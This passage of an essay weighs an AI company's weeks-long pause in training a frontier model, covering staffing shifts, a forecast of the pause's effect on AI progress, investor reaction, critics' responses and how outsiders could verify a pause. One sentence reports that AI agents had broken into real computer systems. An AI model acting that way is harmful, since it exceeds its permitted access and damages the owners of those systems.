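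Anthropic held back without a rule requiring it to, which is evidence against the view that it never would. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. That is a lot of staff to move just for show. Its delay will also last at least six weeks, longer than that of OpenAI, which had a written rule to halt but restarted its largest training run in August after three weeks.

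Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the training delay, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, roughly 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it for every new model, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

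Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Karnofsky had warned in February that a company pausing alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. The rise in the share price is some evidence against that, but newly listed shares move a lot for many reasons. He had also tied his warning to the politics of the time, and by November AI agents had broken into real systems and voters had just elected a Congress much keener on regulation.

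The circumstances also make the pause a fairly easy test. Anthropic had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier. It faced protests outside its offices, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. If the criticism did, public anger was still working as an enforcement mechanism, much as Mowshowitz had said it should. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. In the spring he had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. A six-week pause with research continuing probably doesn't meet that condition.

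Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a pause from the ordinary gap between two training runs. At present they mostly can't, though METR's researchers inside Anthropic could find out whether the company had planned to start training in November, and could say so publicly. A written rule would have given outsiders more to check. If Anthropic had published the attacks that its filters must withstand before releases resume, anyone could later ask whether the filters had withstood them. It does not appear to have published such a standard, so when it releases its next frontier model, the public won't know whether the filters improved or the company decided to stop waiting.
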